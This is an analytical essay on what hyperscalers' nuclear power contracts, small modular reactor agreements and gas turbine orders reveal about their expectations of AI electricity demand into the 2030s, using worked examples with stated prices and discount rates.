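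The company could still expect to profit if it thought it could resell the power for more than about $67. But it would be odd for a technology company to bet on electricity prices with power it doesn't expect to need. The Associated Press reports that the technology companies behind two of the three restarts will pay a premium for large amounts of carbon-free power, so they should expect to lose money on resale unless prices rise.

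A buyer that was certain its need for electricity would disappear by 2030 therefore wouldn't have signed these contracts, unless the exit terms are far more generous than anything the sellers have disclosed. This applies whether the buyer expected AI to collapse as a business, governments to shut down its data centers for good, or AI to soon run on so little electricity that its existing supply would be enough.

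Hardly anyone is certain of such things, and uncertainty changes the result. In the same example, the long contract is better if the chance of not needing the power after 2029 is below about 31 percent.

An executive can expect radical change and still be well under that threshold. Suppose an executive sees a 50 percent chance that AI will automate most work by 2030, and a one-in-three chance that, if it does, the company will have power it doesn't want. Together, these give about a 17 percent chance of unwanted power. A 5 percent chance of a slump in AI without any transformation raises the total to 22 percent, so the company should sign. Even an executive who was certain of radical change by 2030 should sign if the chance of that change making the power useless was no more than 30 percent.

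The threshold depends on invented prices, and a buyer with a costly contract and poor resale terms would need to be more confident that it will keep needing the power. But radical change affects the calculation only by changing the chance that the company stops needing power. Someone who thinks automated researchers will fill every available data center would put that chance lower than a gradualist who worries about a bubble.

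In the same year that Hassabis forecast AGI within two to three years, Google signed contracts for 3.6 GW of nuclear power over 15 and 20 years. That is hard to explain if expecting AGI soon is incompatible with expecting to need power for that long. But the people who buy Google's electricity may not share his forecast, or they may share it and expect to need the power anyway, and the contracts don't show which.

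Meta's contract with Vistra leads to a similar conclusion. Its deliveries of extra power keep growing until 2034, so Meta must have thought it would probably want electricity in the mid-2030s, though it need not have expected the economy using that electricity to look much like today's.

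## Small modular reactor agreements and power that arrives in the 2030s

Google, Amazon and Meta have also backed reactors that nobody has built yet. Their four main agreements could eventually provide about 9.5 GW, but none is due before 2030 and most is due between 2032 and 2039. A company that expected radical change by 2030 would seem to have even less reason to sign these agreements than to buy power from a plant that is already running.

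Most of the planned reactors are small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MW each and would be built largely in factories. Meta's biggest agreement is for a 345 MW advanced reactor design, which is too large to be an SMR but raises the same questions about timing and commitment.

### Why late power is harder to explain

If a firm expects radical change before 2032, a contract with a reactor due that year requires it to pay something before the change and gives it no power until afterward. Wanting power before the change therefore can't explain the contract. With a running reactor, the firm might sign for the first few years of power and treat the later payments as unimportant.

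Suppose a developer charges a firm $100 million today for the right to buy 690 MW for 20 years, starting in 2032, at $100 per MWh. If AI makes electricity scarce and the market price reaches $140, the firm saves $40 on each of about 6 million MWh a year, or $242 million a year. At a discount rate of 8 percent, 20 years of those savings are worth about $1.5 billion today. The firm should pay if it sees more than about a 7 percent chance that the developer delivers and the price reaches $140.

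Someone who expects explosive growth would use a discount rate of 31 percent, which makes the same savings worth only about $154 million today. At that rate, the firm would need to be 65 percent sure before paying.

These prices are invented, but they show that at ordinary discount rates a firm can buy a right to power in the 2030s while thinking it will probably never use it. They also show that a firm giving little weight to the 2030s would be reluctant to pay even for that right.

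A firm could still sign because it expected AI to cause a shortage of electricity. But in Binder's scenario, electricity generation has already quadrupled by 2036. Reactors that arrive between 2032 and 2035 would be running for only the end of the shortage, and any delay could make them miss it.

### The main agreements

Google's agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power covers up to 500 MW. The first 50 MW should come in 2030 from Hermes 2, a plant in Tennessee, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026), which lists deals by legal form. Kairos has a PPA to sell that power to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility whose grid supplies Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Google presumably has its own arrangement with TVA.

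Amazon works with X-energy, which is developing an 80 MW helium-cooled reactor called the Xe-100. The two companies aim to have more than 5 GW running in the United States by 2039, which would take more than 60 reactors. X-energy (2026) described this target as an "option" in slides for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The first project under that target is Cascade, in Washington state. Amazon is paying for development work by Energy Northwest, a consortium of public utilities, and has the right to buy power from the first four reactors, which would total 320 MW. The plant could grow to 960 MW. Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) reports that nobody has disclosed a price, a contract length or a delivery date for Amazon's power.

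In October 2026 Amazon agreed to fund early work on another 960 MW plant, in Indiana, with X-energy and the utility AEP. If AEP goes ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant (Walton 2026, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*).

Meta announced two agreements in January 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*). Meta will help fund two of TerraPower's 345 MW Natrium reactors, for delivery as early as 2032, and has rights to energy from up to six more by 2035. It will also prepay for power from a 1.2 GW campus that Oklo plans in Ohio. Oklo hopes to open the first phase as early as 2030 and the rest by 2034.

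The table runs roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Buyer and project | Capacity | Target date | What the buyer has agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cascade expansion and later X-energy projects | About 3,700 MW | By 2039 | Option |
| Meta, six later TerraPower reactors | 2,100 MW | By 2035 | Rights to the energy |
| Google, later Kairos reactors | 450 MW | After 2030 | Development agreement |
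| Amazon, Indiana | 960 MW | Not disclosed | Development funding in stages |
| Amazon, first four reactors at Cascade | 320 MW | Early 2030s | Development funding and a right to buy |
| Meta, first two TerraPower reactors | 690 MW | From 2032 | Development funding |
| Meta, Oklo campus | 1,200 MW | 2030 to 2034 | Development funding and prepayment |
| Google, Hermes 2 | 50 MW | 2030 | PPA between Kairos and TVA |

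Even if every developer met its target, only Hermes 2 and the first phase of Oklo's campus would be running by the end of 2030.

The table omits some looser arrangements. Amazon has also agreed to pay for SMR development at Dominion's North Anna plant in Virginia, but X-energy does not count that site among its announced US projects. Google is providing early capital to Elementl Power, which will prepare at least three sites for reactors and had not chosen a reactor design by May 2026.

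### From letter of intent to binding contract

A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. Equinix, which rents out data center space, has one with Oklo that goes further than most. It gives Equinix first claim for 36 months on 100 to 500 MW from certain reactors, at prices to be agreed later. Equinix also prepaid $25 million, which it can put toward power or use as an option on Oklo's stock, according to Pillsbury.

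A company with an option on later reactors pays nothing more unless it exercises the option. X-energy's April 2026 prospectus describes a pipeline of 144 reactors, totaling more than 11 GW, for its three main customers, assuming that each "exercises its contingent rights in full". In the same document, X-energy warns investors that customers may not exercise their options and that nobody has made a final investment decision on any of its reactors.

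Development funding pays for design, site studies and licensing. The funder loses what it has spent if the project fails, but can often stop before the next payment. Amazon provides some of its funding for the Cascade and Indiana projects only when they reach agreed milestones, and X-energy calls both arrangements preliminary. X-energy has also warned that a change in Amazon's priorities could affect both projects at once, according to Voltgrid News.

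An equity stake gives an investor part of the developer but no electricity. Amazon's stake in X-energy could pay off even if Amazon never bought electricity from its reactors, for example if other customers ordered them. X-energy's shares have traded on Nasdaq since April 2026, which should eventually make the stake fairly easy to sell.

A prepayment is a stronger sign that the buyer wants power, because the buyer gives up cash years before delivery. How much stronger depends on the size of the payment and whether the developer must return it if the reactor never runs. Neither is public for Meta's agreement with Oklo.

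Only a binding power purchase agreement (PPA) obliges a customer to keep buying power once the plant is running. The PPA for Hermes 2 covers about 0.5 percent of the 9.5 GW, and the customer is a utility. No hyperscaler has announced its own binding PPA for power from an unbuilt reactor.

Under a looser definition that counts specific plants whose development hyperscalers are helping to fund, about a third of the total is firm. The rest consists of options, rights and targets for later reactors. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Builds a Nuclear Supply Chain for the AI Era* calls the TerraPower deal an "option set".

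### How much money is at risk

The largest disclosed sum is a $500 million investment in X-energy in October 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *Kentucky, X-energy collaborate on potential deployments* reports that Amazon led a group that included the investor Ken Griffin and the University of Michigan, so Amazon's own share was less than the full amount Pillsbury credits to it. Amazon, Google and Meta have not said how much they are spending on development or prepayments.

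For comparison, Pillsbury values Amazon's 17-year contract for power from the existing Susquehanna plant at $18 billion. Analysts expect the five largest hyperscalers to invest roughly $2 billion a day in 2026, so the $500 million equals about six hours of their spending.

Others have more at stake in X-energy's reactor. The US government has agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion toward the first plant and its fuel factory, and had paid $438 million by the end of 2025. Investors put about $1 billion into X-energy when it went public.

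The undisclosed amounts could be large. In November 2026, Oklo (2026) announced contracts for enough fuel to run up to five of its reactors for several years, with deliveries from 2029, and said that Meta's prepayment supported the purchase. Five reactors at the planned 75 MW each would provide 375 MW, less than a third of the Ohio campus's capacity. Some of the fuel may go to a reactor in Idaho.

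### Licensing and construction

TerraPower's first Natrium plant, in Wyoming, is further along than the reactors that Meta and Amazon are backing. The NRC has given it a construction permit, the first for a commercial US reactor that isn't cooled by ordinary water, and TerraPower announced the official start of construction in April 2026. Its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) reports that the companies couldn't agree on terms for the next phase, and that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October.

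TerraPower says its Natrium plant will still enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). In 2022, the company delayed its original 2028 target by at least two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off the only commercial source of the plant's fuel.

Meta's first two Natrium reactors are due as early as 2032, a year after TerraPower's Wyoming plant. The reactors didn't have a site when Meta signed, and the terms with TerraPower were less developed than those with Oklo, according to *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (American Nuclear Society). If the Wyoming plant runs late, TerraPower will have to either build Meta's reactors before it has operated a Natrium reactor or delay them too.

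X-energy plans to build its first four reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* puts the NRC's decision on a construction permit in the first half of 2027. Dow can end its agreements with X-energy at any time without giving a reason. The Texas reactors are supposed to show that the design works, so canceling them would probably delay Amazon's reactors as well.

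Cascade, Amazon's project in Washington, hasn't applied for a permit yet but should in the first half of 2027. The NRC was already reviewing the Texas application in June 2025, so a review of similar length would give Cascade its permit around 2029. A second review of the same design could go faster, but Cascade is very unlikely to produce power before 2030.

Fuel could also cause delays. The Xe-100 needs uranium enriched to 15.5 percent, compared with less than 5 percent in today's large reactors, and few suppliers can provide it. X-energy's first fuel factory will be able to supply 11 reactors, but the Texas plant and Amazon's two projects would need fuel for 28 if Cascade grew to its full size.

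The NRC approved construction of an earlier, smaller version of Hermes 2 in 2024. Oklo has had more trouble. It points out that it was the first company to submit a custom combined license application for an advanced reactor, but the NRC rejected that application in 2022 for lacking information.

### How the NuScale project ended

The best-known US agreement for SMRs collapsed in 2023. UAMPS, a Utah-based group of about 50 local utilities, planned to buy reactors from the developer NuScale and build them at a federal laboratory in Idaho. By 2021 it planned six reactors totaling 462 MW, with the first due to start running in 2029.

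In January 2023 the estimated cost of the UAMPS and NuScale project rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20 million per MW. The target price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per MWh, even after federal subsidies. The local utilities could withdraw at agreed points, and some already had. The project needed them to commit to buying 80 percent of its output by early 2024, but they had committed to only about a quarter. UAMPS and NuScale canceled the project in November 2023.

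These utilities still expected their towns to need electricity, but they were unwilling to pay that much for it or risk another price increase. If Amazon dropped Cascade, the most likely reason would also be the cost of the reactors, so outsiders would learn little about Amazon's view of AI.

Hyperscalers can afford much higher prices than small towns can. Pillsbury puts Microsoft's price at Three Mile Island at roughly $100 per MWh, more than the price that helped end the NuScale project, though the companies haven't confirmed the figure. But Microsoft's contract is for a reactor whose design had already run for decades. X-energy is still designing the Xe-100 and warns that its cost estimates may be wrong, so it would struggle to offer Amazon a reliable fixed price. The lack of binding PPAs may therefore reflect unfinished reactor designs more than doubts about demand.

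NuScale is still in business. Its partner ENTRA1 plans up to 6 GW of NuScale reactors for TVA, 13 times the capacity of the canceled project. Pillsbury lists no delivery date for them.

### A forecast, an option or good publicity

These agreements could reflect a real forecast that AI will need a lot of power in the 2030s. Meta asked developers for proposals in December 2024 and signed 13 months later, which suggests it was looking for new supply rather than accepting whatever a developer offered. It also chose projects due between 2030 and 2035. However, the developers plan to raise capital from others too, so Meta may not have to pay for most of the construction.

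Companies have generally made weaker commitments to power that arrives later. Google signed firm contracts for 3.6 GW from existing reactors. Corio (2026), writing for Google the same month in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, explained that upgrading reactors adds power years sooner than building new ones. Google's 890 MW of upgrades should be finished before the end of 2032. So far, the company has helped arrange a power purchase agreement for only 50 MW from new reactors.

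That pattern fits better with the idea that companies are buying cheap options. An option lets a firm spend a little now and decide later, which is useful if it doesn't know whether the 2030s will bring an AI boom, a slump or much better reactors. It also suits a firm that thinks radical change by 2030 is likely but far from certain. Because people who expect gradual change and people who expect upheaval can both find the same option worth its price, holding one is weak evidence of either view.

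Companies probably also sign these agreements for publicity and political reasons. Amazon promoted the Indiana project as a step toward its climate pledge and said it would pay its full costs without passing them on to others. In its announcement, Meta stressed American leadership in AI and jobs in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Announcing several gigawatts of future nuclear power helps a company answer complaints about electricity bills and emissions, even if most of the reactors are never built. The White House pledge to bring new power generation has added to this incentive since March 2026.

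A desire for publicity can explain big announcements with small or undisclosed payments. It doesn't explain well why Meta has helped Oklo buy fuel three years ahead, since a press release would have cost much less. But a company could want both publicity and an option on future power, and the two motives often lead to the same behavior.

Larger deposits would help show why a company signed an agreement. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to put down a nonrefundable few hundred million dollars for reactor vessels or other parts that take years to make. A company buying an option might pay that much if the parts were useful elsewhere or the developer had nearly finished its first plant. A company confident about its demand in the 2030s might pay before either was true.

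The timing of companies' decisions to exercise their options would also matter. If Meta committed to the six later Natrium reactors before the Wyoming plant had run, it would give up the chance to wait and see, which is the main purpose of an option. A commitment made after the plant was running and power prices had risen would be much stronger evidence of conditions in the 2030s than of what Meta expected in 2026.

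The Indiana plant may provide the clearest test of how long Amazon expects its demand to last. A contract that covers the plant's whole cost would presumably make Amazon pay for overruns as well as for decades of power. If Amazon signed one before AEP started building, and could not leave without a large payment, neither publicity nor the wish for a cheap option on future power would explain the decision well. Amazon would have to think it very likely that it would still want the electricity in the late 2030s and 2040s, whatever AI had done to the economy by then.

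## Gas turbine orders and the demand for fast power

The reactors that Google, Amazon and Meta are backing will supply very little power before 2030, so a company that wants to open a data center in 2027 or 2028 often turns to gas turbines, which burn natural gas to spin a generator. The three largest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, have sold years of production in advance, and GE Vernova is already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

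Gas turbine orders are weaker evidence than 20-year nuclear contracts that the industry expects AI to keep growing well into the 2030s. A data center company that pays extra for a generator it can have next year must think that power will be worth a lot in the next two or three years. A manufacturer that builds a factory must think that orders will last long enough to pay for it. These expectations cover different periods, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

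### What an order book contains

A customer usually starts with a slot reservation, which is a place in the turbine maker's production queue. The reservation becomes a firm order when the customer commits to buying the turbine. GE Vernova (2026) said on its July 2026 results call that it doesn't book an order until the project has a firm path to meeting its schedule, including a gas pipeline and a contractor to build the plant. Customers make down payments on both reservations and orders, often years before delivery.

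At the end of June, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract: 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations not yet converted to orders. The company had been shipping about 3 GW a quarter and planned to raise that to 5 GW, or 20 GW a year, from July. At that rate, delivering all 116 GW would take almost six years.

Most new business starts as reservations. GE Vernova began the quarter with 44 GW of orders and 56 GW of reservations. During the quarter it shipped 3 GW, and customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The company ended with 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of reservations, so it must have signed about 17 GW of new reservations and only about 2 GW of orders without a prior reservation.

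The more money a customer would lose by cancelling a turbine reservation, the better the reservation is as a sign of future demand. The same is true of the options that hyperscalers hold on unbuilt reactors.

By the end of September, the total had reached 122 GW, and GE Vernova (2026) expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. A year earlier, GE Vernova (2025) had reported 62 GW.

Siemens Energy had 69 GW of gas turbines on order at the end of June, after booking 15 GW in three months and shipping 6 GW, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. That is more than GE Vernova has on firm order, although Siemens Energy's order book looks much smaller because the usual figure leaves out reservations. With reservations included, the company expected to have 90 to 100 GW by the end of its fiscal year in September, as S&P Global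 reported in June. It expects reservations to turn into orders within six to 12 months on average, so customers have to commit well before delivery.

Mitsubishi had 32 to 35 GW of gas turbines on order, up from 23 GW in 2025, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

| Maker | Firm orders, mid-2026 | Including reservations | Output | Planned expansion |
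|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW | 20 GW a year from July 2026 | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW expected by September | 15–16 GW in 2026 | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | – | – | Double its 2024 capacity |

### How much of it is for data centers

In both April and July 2026, GE Vernova said that roughly 80 percent of its total was for traditional customers and 20 percent was for data centers. The data center share in July was therefore about 23 GW.

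The true share is probably higher, because the 20 percent covers only turbines that GE Vernova (2026) describes as "explicitly supporting data centers". If a utility orders a turbine because data centers are moving into its territory, GE Vernova presumably counts the utility as a traditional customer.

But a lot of the demand comes from elsewhere. GE Vernova has contracts with about 100 customers in 26 countries. It has more than 10 GW of large turbines running or under way in Taiwan, and it signed customers in Brazil and Qatar in the spring. Six of the ten large turbines Mitsubishi sold in the same quarter were for Japan.

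Data centers aren't the main reason the order book has grown, either. In May 2025, GE Vernova had 29 GW of orders and 21 GW of reservations, and only about a third of the reservations were for data centers, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). Eric Gray, who runs the company's gas business, called data centers "one of the smaller slivers" of the market. So at least 7 GW was for data centers and at most 43 GW was for other customers. By July 2026, the amount for other customers had risen to about 93 GW, which means the order book excluding data centers had more than doubled in 14 months.

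AI demand has probably also delayed some orders from other buyers. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said in August that so much capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that buyers with other uses for turbines had put off their decisions. Some of those buyers might take over production slots if data center companies dropped out. Turbine makers therefore depend less on AI than headlines suggest, and a full order book is weaker evidence of what AI companies expect.

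### What buyers pay for speed

The clearest evidence of what AI companies want is on-site power, which they build beside a data center so that it doesn't have to rely on the public grid. *Mapping the Shadow Grid* (Haider and Burch, 2026) reports that companies have announced 56 GW of it in the United States, across at least 47 data centers. They announced nearly 90 percent of that in 2025. In the most crowded markets, a grid connection can take seven years.

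Natural gas supplies about three-quarters of the on-site capacity whose source is known. But the most efficient gas plants, which use a turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity, need large turbines, which have a wait of five to seven years. Two-thirds of the developers planning gas projects don't yet know who will make their turbines, so much of the 56 GW may never get built.

Developers in a hurry are buying almost anything else that generates power:

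- OpenAI and Oracle's second Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, will start with 210 gas engines and no grid connection, and should grow to 1.4 GW.
- Meta has proposed a 366 MW plant made up of 813 small generators for its data center in El Paso.
- American Electric Power, a utility group, agreed in 2024 to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for AI sites. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it.
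- Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, a company that is still developing the aircraft engine on which it based them.

Getting power sooner costs more. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, can be running about six months after they ship, while a heavy-duty turbine can take another 18 months to install. GE Vernova said that selling more aeroderivatives had raised its average price per kilowatt. Smaller turbines also tend to burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the best heavy-duty turbines.

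The premium for on-site power is small next to the revenue a data center can earn, which Haider and Burch put at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Suppose on-site power costs $50 more per MWh than grid power, a hypothetical but large difference. A 1 GW data center running around the clock would pay about $440 million more a year, or 4 percent of its revenue. Paying that is an easy choice if the alternative is to wait years for a grid connection.

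The equipment can also pay for itself quickly. Meta's El Paso plant would cost $473 million. A 366 MW data center earning at the midpoint of that range would take in about $4 billion a year, enough to cover the plant's cost in six weeks. Most of that revenue has to pay for chips, but even if only a tenth were left as profit, the plant would pay for itself in 14 months.

A company that recovers its investment in 14 months doesn't need to predict demand in 2035. A buyer who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 would pay for early power because power that arrives in 2032 would come too late. A buyer who expects gradual progress would pay for it too, because its chips are losing value and its customers are waiting. The purchases are strong evidence that getting power soon is worth a premium, but they do little to show how fast buyers expect AI to progress.

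### Do turbine factories need decades of demand?

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean argue that suppliers of turbines, transformers and copper wire for data centers will be slow to expand. Their factories last for decades, and at ordinary profit margins a new one is worth building only if AI demand continues for 10 to 30 years. Patel and Dean describe these suppliers as "not AGI pilled", meaning they don't plan around AI transforming the world. The suppliers are old industrial companies with low margins, and earlier swings in demand have hurt them badly.

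If this is right, a turbine manufacturer's decision to expand would be much better evidence about the 2030s than any purchase by a data center company, because the manufacturer would be risking its own money on orders it didn't have yet.

GE Vernova has raised its targets quickly. In December 2025 it was aiming for 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. By July 2026 it had added a target of 30 GW in 2030, 50% above its current rate. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025, and Mitsubishi is doubling its capacity.

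But these expansions don't seem to need close to 10 years of demand. GE Vernova is installing new machinery in factories it already owns, with about 400 machines due by the end of 2026, and says customers' down payments are funding the growth.

The company hasn't put a price on reaching 30 GW, but a rough calculation shows how short the payback could be. If output stays at 24 GW in 2029 and reaches 30 GW in 2030 and 2031, the expansion will produce 28 GW more by the end of 2031 than a steady 20 GW a year would have. Patel and Dean's figures imply a price of about $1 billion per GW. GE Vernova's power business earns a margin of 18.8 percent before interest, tax and depreciation. The extra output would then earn

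28 × $1 billion × 0.188 ≈ $5.3 billion

In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment across the whole company, a rate of $5.6 billion every two years. Unless the turbine expansion alone costs about that much, it should pay for itself by the end of 2031. The company expects that by this December it will have sold nearly all of its output through 2030 and more than half of its 2031 output. The margin used in this estimate overstates the profit on turbine sales because it includes servicing, which usually earns more. On the other hand, turbine prices have risen since Patel and Dean wrote.

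A payback period of 10 to 30 years is far too long for this kind of expansion. Patel and Dean partly expected this, because they suggested that hyperscalers could pay very high margins, which would shorten the payback. Turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion from 100 GW over five years, and an extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of their capital spending.

ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, although some of the increase comes from selling a more expensive mix of equipment. All of its customers are paying these prices, not just the hyperscalers. Manufacturers have responded by increasing supply, and at their current rates, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone would build 100 GW in less than three years.

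### What the makers have avoided

Patel and Dean seem right that turbine makers are cautious. GE Vernova has re-equipped existing plants instead of opening new ones, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. New plants would need a long boom to justify the investment.

The company had money to invest. By July, it had returned about $4 billion to shareholders in 2026, nearly three times what it had spent on research and capital investment. In October its board doubled the size of its share repurchase program to $20 billion, and it agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes grid equipment. If the company had expected electricity generation to quadruple by 2036, as in Binder's scenario, it could have put some of that cash to better use by building turbine factories.

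Another, more ordinary explanation is that turbines need large castings and forgings that few suppliers can make, and a new assembly hall wouldn't increase the supply of these parts. Buying back shares is also a bet on the company's future profits, though not on a particular factory.

The makers' statements about their plans cover only the next four or five years. According to Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Q1 2026 (Media) earnings summary*, Siemens Energy expects demand to stay high through 2030 and has planned its capacity to match. When an analyst asked Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, about orders for 2032, he said customers were discussing them but he needed more time before he could say when they would sign. Hiroshi Nishio, Mitsubishi's chief financial officer, said that doubling capacity didn't mean the company was immediately trying to book twice as many orders.

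Strazik talks about a "multi-decade growth opportunity", but he was speaking to investors, and his spending plans don't depend on it. Jaffe cites an analyst at BNP Paribas who thinks GE Vernova will move to 30 GW only if it firms up enough future orders. If so, GE Vernova also has the option not to expand.

GE Vernova can also use the added capacity to service turbines. About 130 of its largest turbines are running today, and those under contract will bring the number to 325. Each needs a major overhaul every four years, so by the mid-2030s the factories will have a lot of servicing work regardless of new orders. The expansion would therefore make some sense even if the company expected new orders to fall sharply after 2031.

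The shortage is drawing in other suppliers. Sonal Patel (2026) reported in September, in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia was returning to the United States. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy by number of US gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline. Selling an existing turbine in another country costs far less than developing one or building a factory, so Ansaldo's return is good evidence that prices are high now but poor evidence of what the company expects in 2035. If anything, more suppliers make a surplus in the early 2030s more likely. Strazik considers heavy-duty turbine supply well balanced with demand for the next five or six years, but finds it harder to judge how many smaller machines will reach the market.

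### The boom of the early 2000s

Turbine makers had an earlier boom around the turn of the century, when US electricity demand seemed about to soar and independent developers rushed to build gas plants and sell into newly competitive wholesale markets. GE, Siemens and others greatly expanded their factories. Then demand for turbines collapsed, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted the makers, according to Patel and Dean. They had too much capacity again for much of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine.

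The orders in that boom were real, and the customers presumably meant to build. But many of them relied on the same forecast, that a growing market would buy whatever they generated. When a shared forecast is wrong, it is wrong for everyone who relied on it, so a hundred orders based on one forecast are not much better evidence than ten.

A turbine maker that remembers the collapse will be careful about expanding even if it is quite optimistic about demand. If it builds too little capacity during a boom, it sells fewer turbines but at higher prices, whereas building too much leaves it paying for idle factories for years. So GE Vernova's reluctance to build new factories doesn't show that it expects demand to end in 2031. It could think there is a 70 percent chance of strong orders until 2040 and still decide not to build because its losses would be too large if those orders didn't come.

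A turbine maker's short commitment doesn't prove that the company is pessimistic about the 2030s, just as a long nuclear contract didn't prove that the buyer was confident about the 2040s.

### How orders can soar when demand has not

An order book can also grow simply because customers start ordering earlier. Suppose customers need 10 GW of turbines a year and order them two years ahead, so the order book holds 20 GW. Then they hear about a shortage and, over the next two years, shift to ordering five years ahead. The order book rises to 50 GW because customers sign 25 GW of orders a year during the shift, two and a half times what they need. Signings then fall back to 10 GW a year, even though the customers' need for power hasn't changed.

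A turbine maker that mistook the 25 GW a year for real growth and built factories to match would have more than twice the capacity it could use.

Some of this is probably happening now. GE Vernova's order book stretched into 2029 in December 2025 and into 2031 by July 2026. Even forecasts made a few weeks ahead have been wrong. In October 2025, Strazik expected the company to have nearly 70 GW under contract by December, according to Utility Dive, but it ended the year with 83 GW.

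New business has been uneven since. GE Vernova (2025) signed 8, 9 and 12 GW in the first three quarters of 2025 and expected more than 20 GW in the fourth. It signed 21 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 20 GW in the second. ServerNews puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at 52 GW, which leaves only about 11 GW for the third quarter.

One quarter's drop is weak evidence of a trend. GE Vernova has little left to sell before 2031, so a new customer must wait about five years for a turbine. To reach its target of 130 GW under contract in December, the company has to sign about 13 GW in the fourth quarter if it ships 5 GW. Still, one would expect a drop if customers had been ordering further and further ahead and were now reaching the limit of how far ahead they would plan. In July, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Strazik whether orders might peak in 2026. Strazik expected the total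 under contract to keep growing through 2027, and said that a lot would depend on how many years ahead customers were ready to sign.

Some customers may also be reserving more turbines than they will use, much as developers in Texas request grid connections in several places for the same project. When AEP Ohio required data centers to commit money, their requests fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW. Turbine reservations already require deposits, so a smaller share of them should be dropped, but 63 GW is a lot of capacity to turn into power plants.

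### What is left for the 2030s

Very little of the order book reflects AI demand after 2031. GE Vernova expects that by the end of this year it will have sold a bit more than half of its 30 GW of production for 2031. If data centers account for one-fifth of those sales, as they do for the whole order book, their share is about 3 GW. The largest of these turbines would start generating in 2032 or 2033. By comparison, the hyperscalers have contracts for about 11 GW from existing reactors, and most of those contracts run into the 2040s.

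Customers who order two kinds of turbine reveal the most about expected demand in the early 2030s. GE Vernova's CEO, Scott Strazik, described some who install aeroderivative turbines now, to get their first power quickly, and also reserve heavy-duty turbines that will ship in 2030 or 2031. A customer that expected to stop needing power by 2030 would buy only the aeroderivative turbines. But Strazik didn't say how many of these customers run data centers, and a reservation commits them to much less than the turbine's full price.

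A new turbine factory would be better evidence if the maker paid for it with its own money and hadn't already sold the first few years of output. A firm order from a hyperscaler for heavy-duty turbines, with delivery in 2033 and a large cancellation fee, would also be better evidence. GE Vernova has no timetable for selling its 2032 turbine output, so orders like that may not appear for a while, even from companies that fully expect to need the power.

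## What a contract costs the buyer if its forecast is wrong

Pillsbury's unconfirmed estimate of $100 per MWh for power from Three Mile Island allows a more realistic example than the invented prices used so far. The example is still only an illustration, and it assumes that Microsoft is allowed to resell the power.

An 835 MW reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 6.58 million MWh a year. At $100 per MWh, a buyer that takes all of it pays $658 million a year, or $13.2 billion over 20 years. Discounted at 8 percent a year, those payments are worth $6.5 billion at the start of delivery.

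### A need that ends after five years

Suppose the buyer stops needing the power after year five and resells it for $60 per MWh. Each year it loses

6.58 million × ($100 − $60) ≈ $263 million

Over 15 years the losses add up to $3.9 billion, which is worth about $1.5 billion at the start of delivery.

The buyer can make up for this in the first five years, while it still needs the power. At the same discount rate, it breaks even if the contract leaves it $58 per MWh better off in those years than it would be without the contract, or about $384 million a year, after paying the $100. Even a buyer certain that its need would end in year five could therefore sign if each MWh was worth at least $158 to it until then. At the 31 percent discount rate of someone who expects explosive growth, a benefit of $14 per MWh would be enough.

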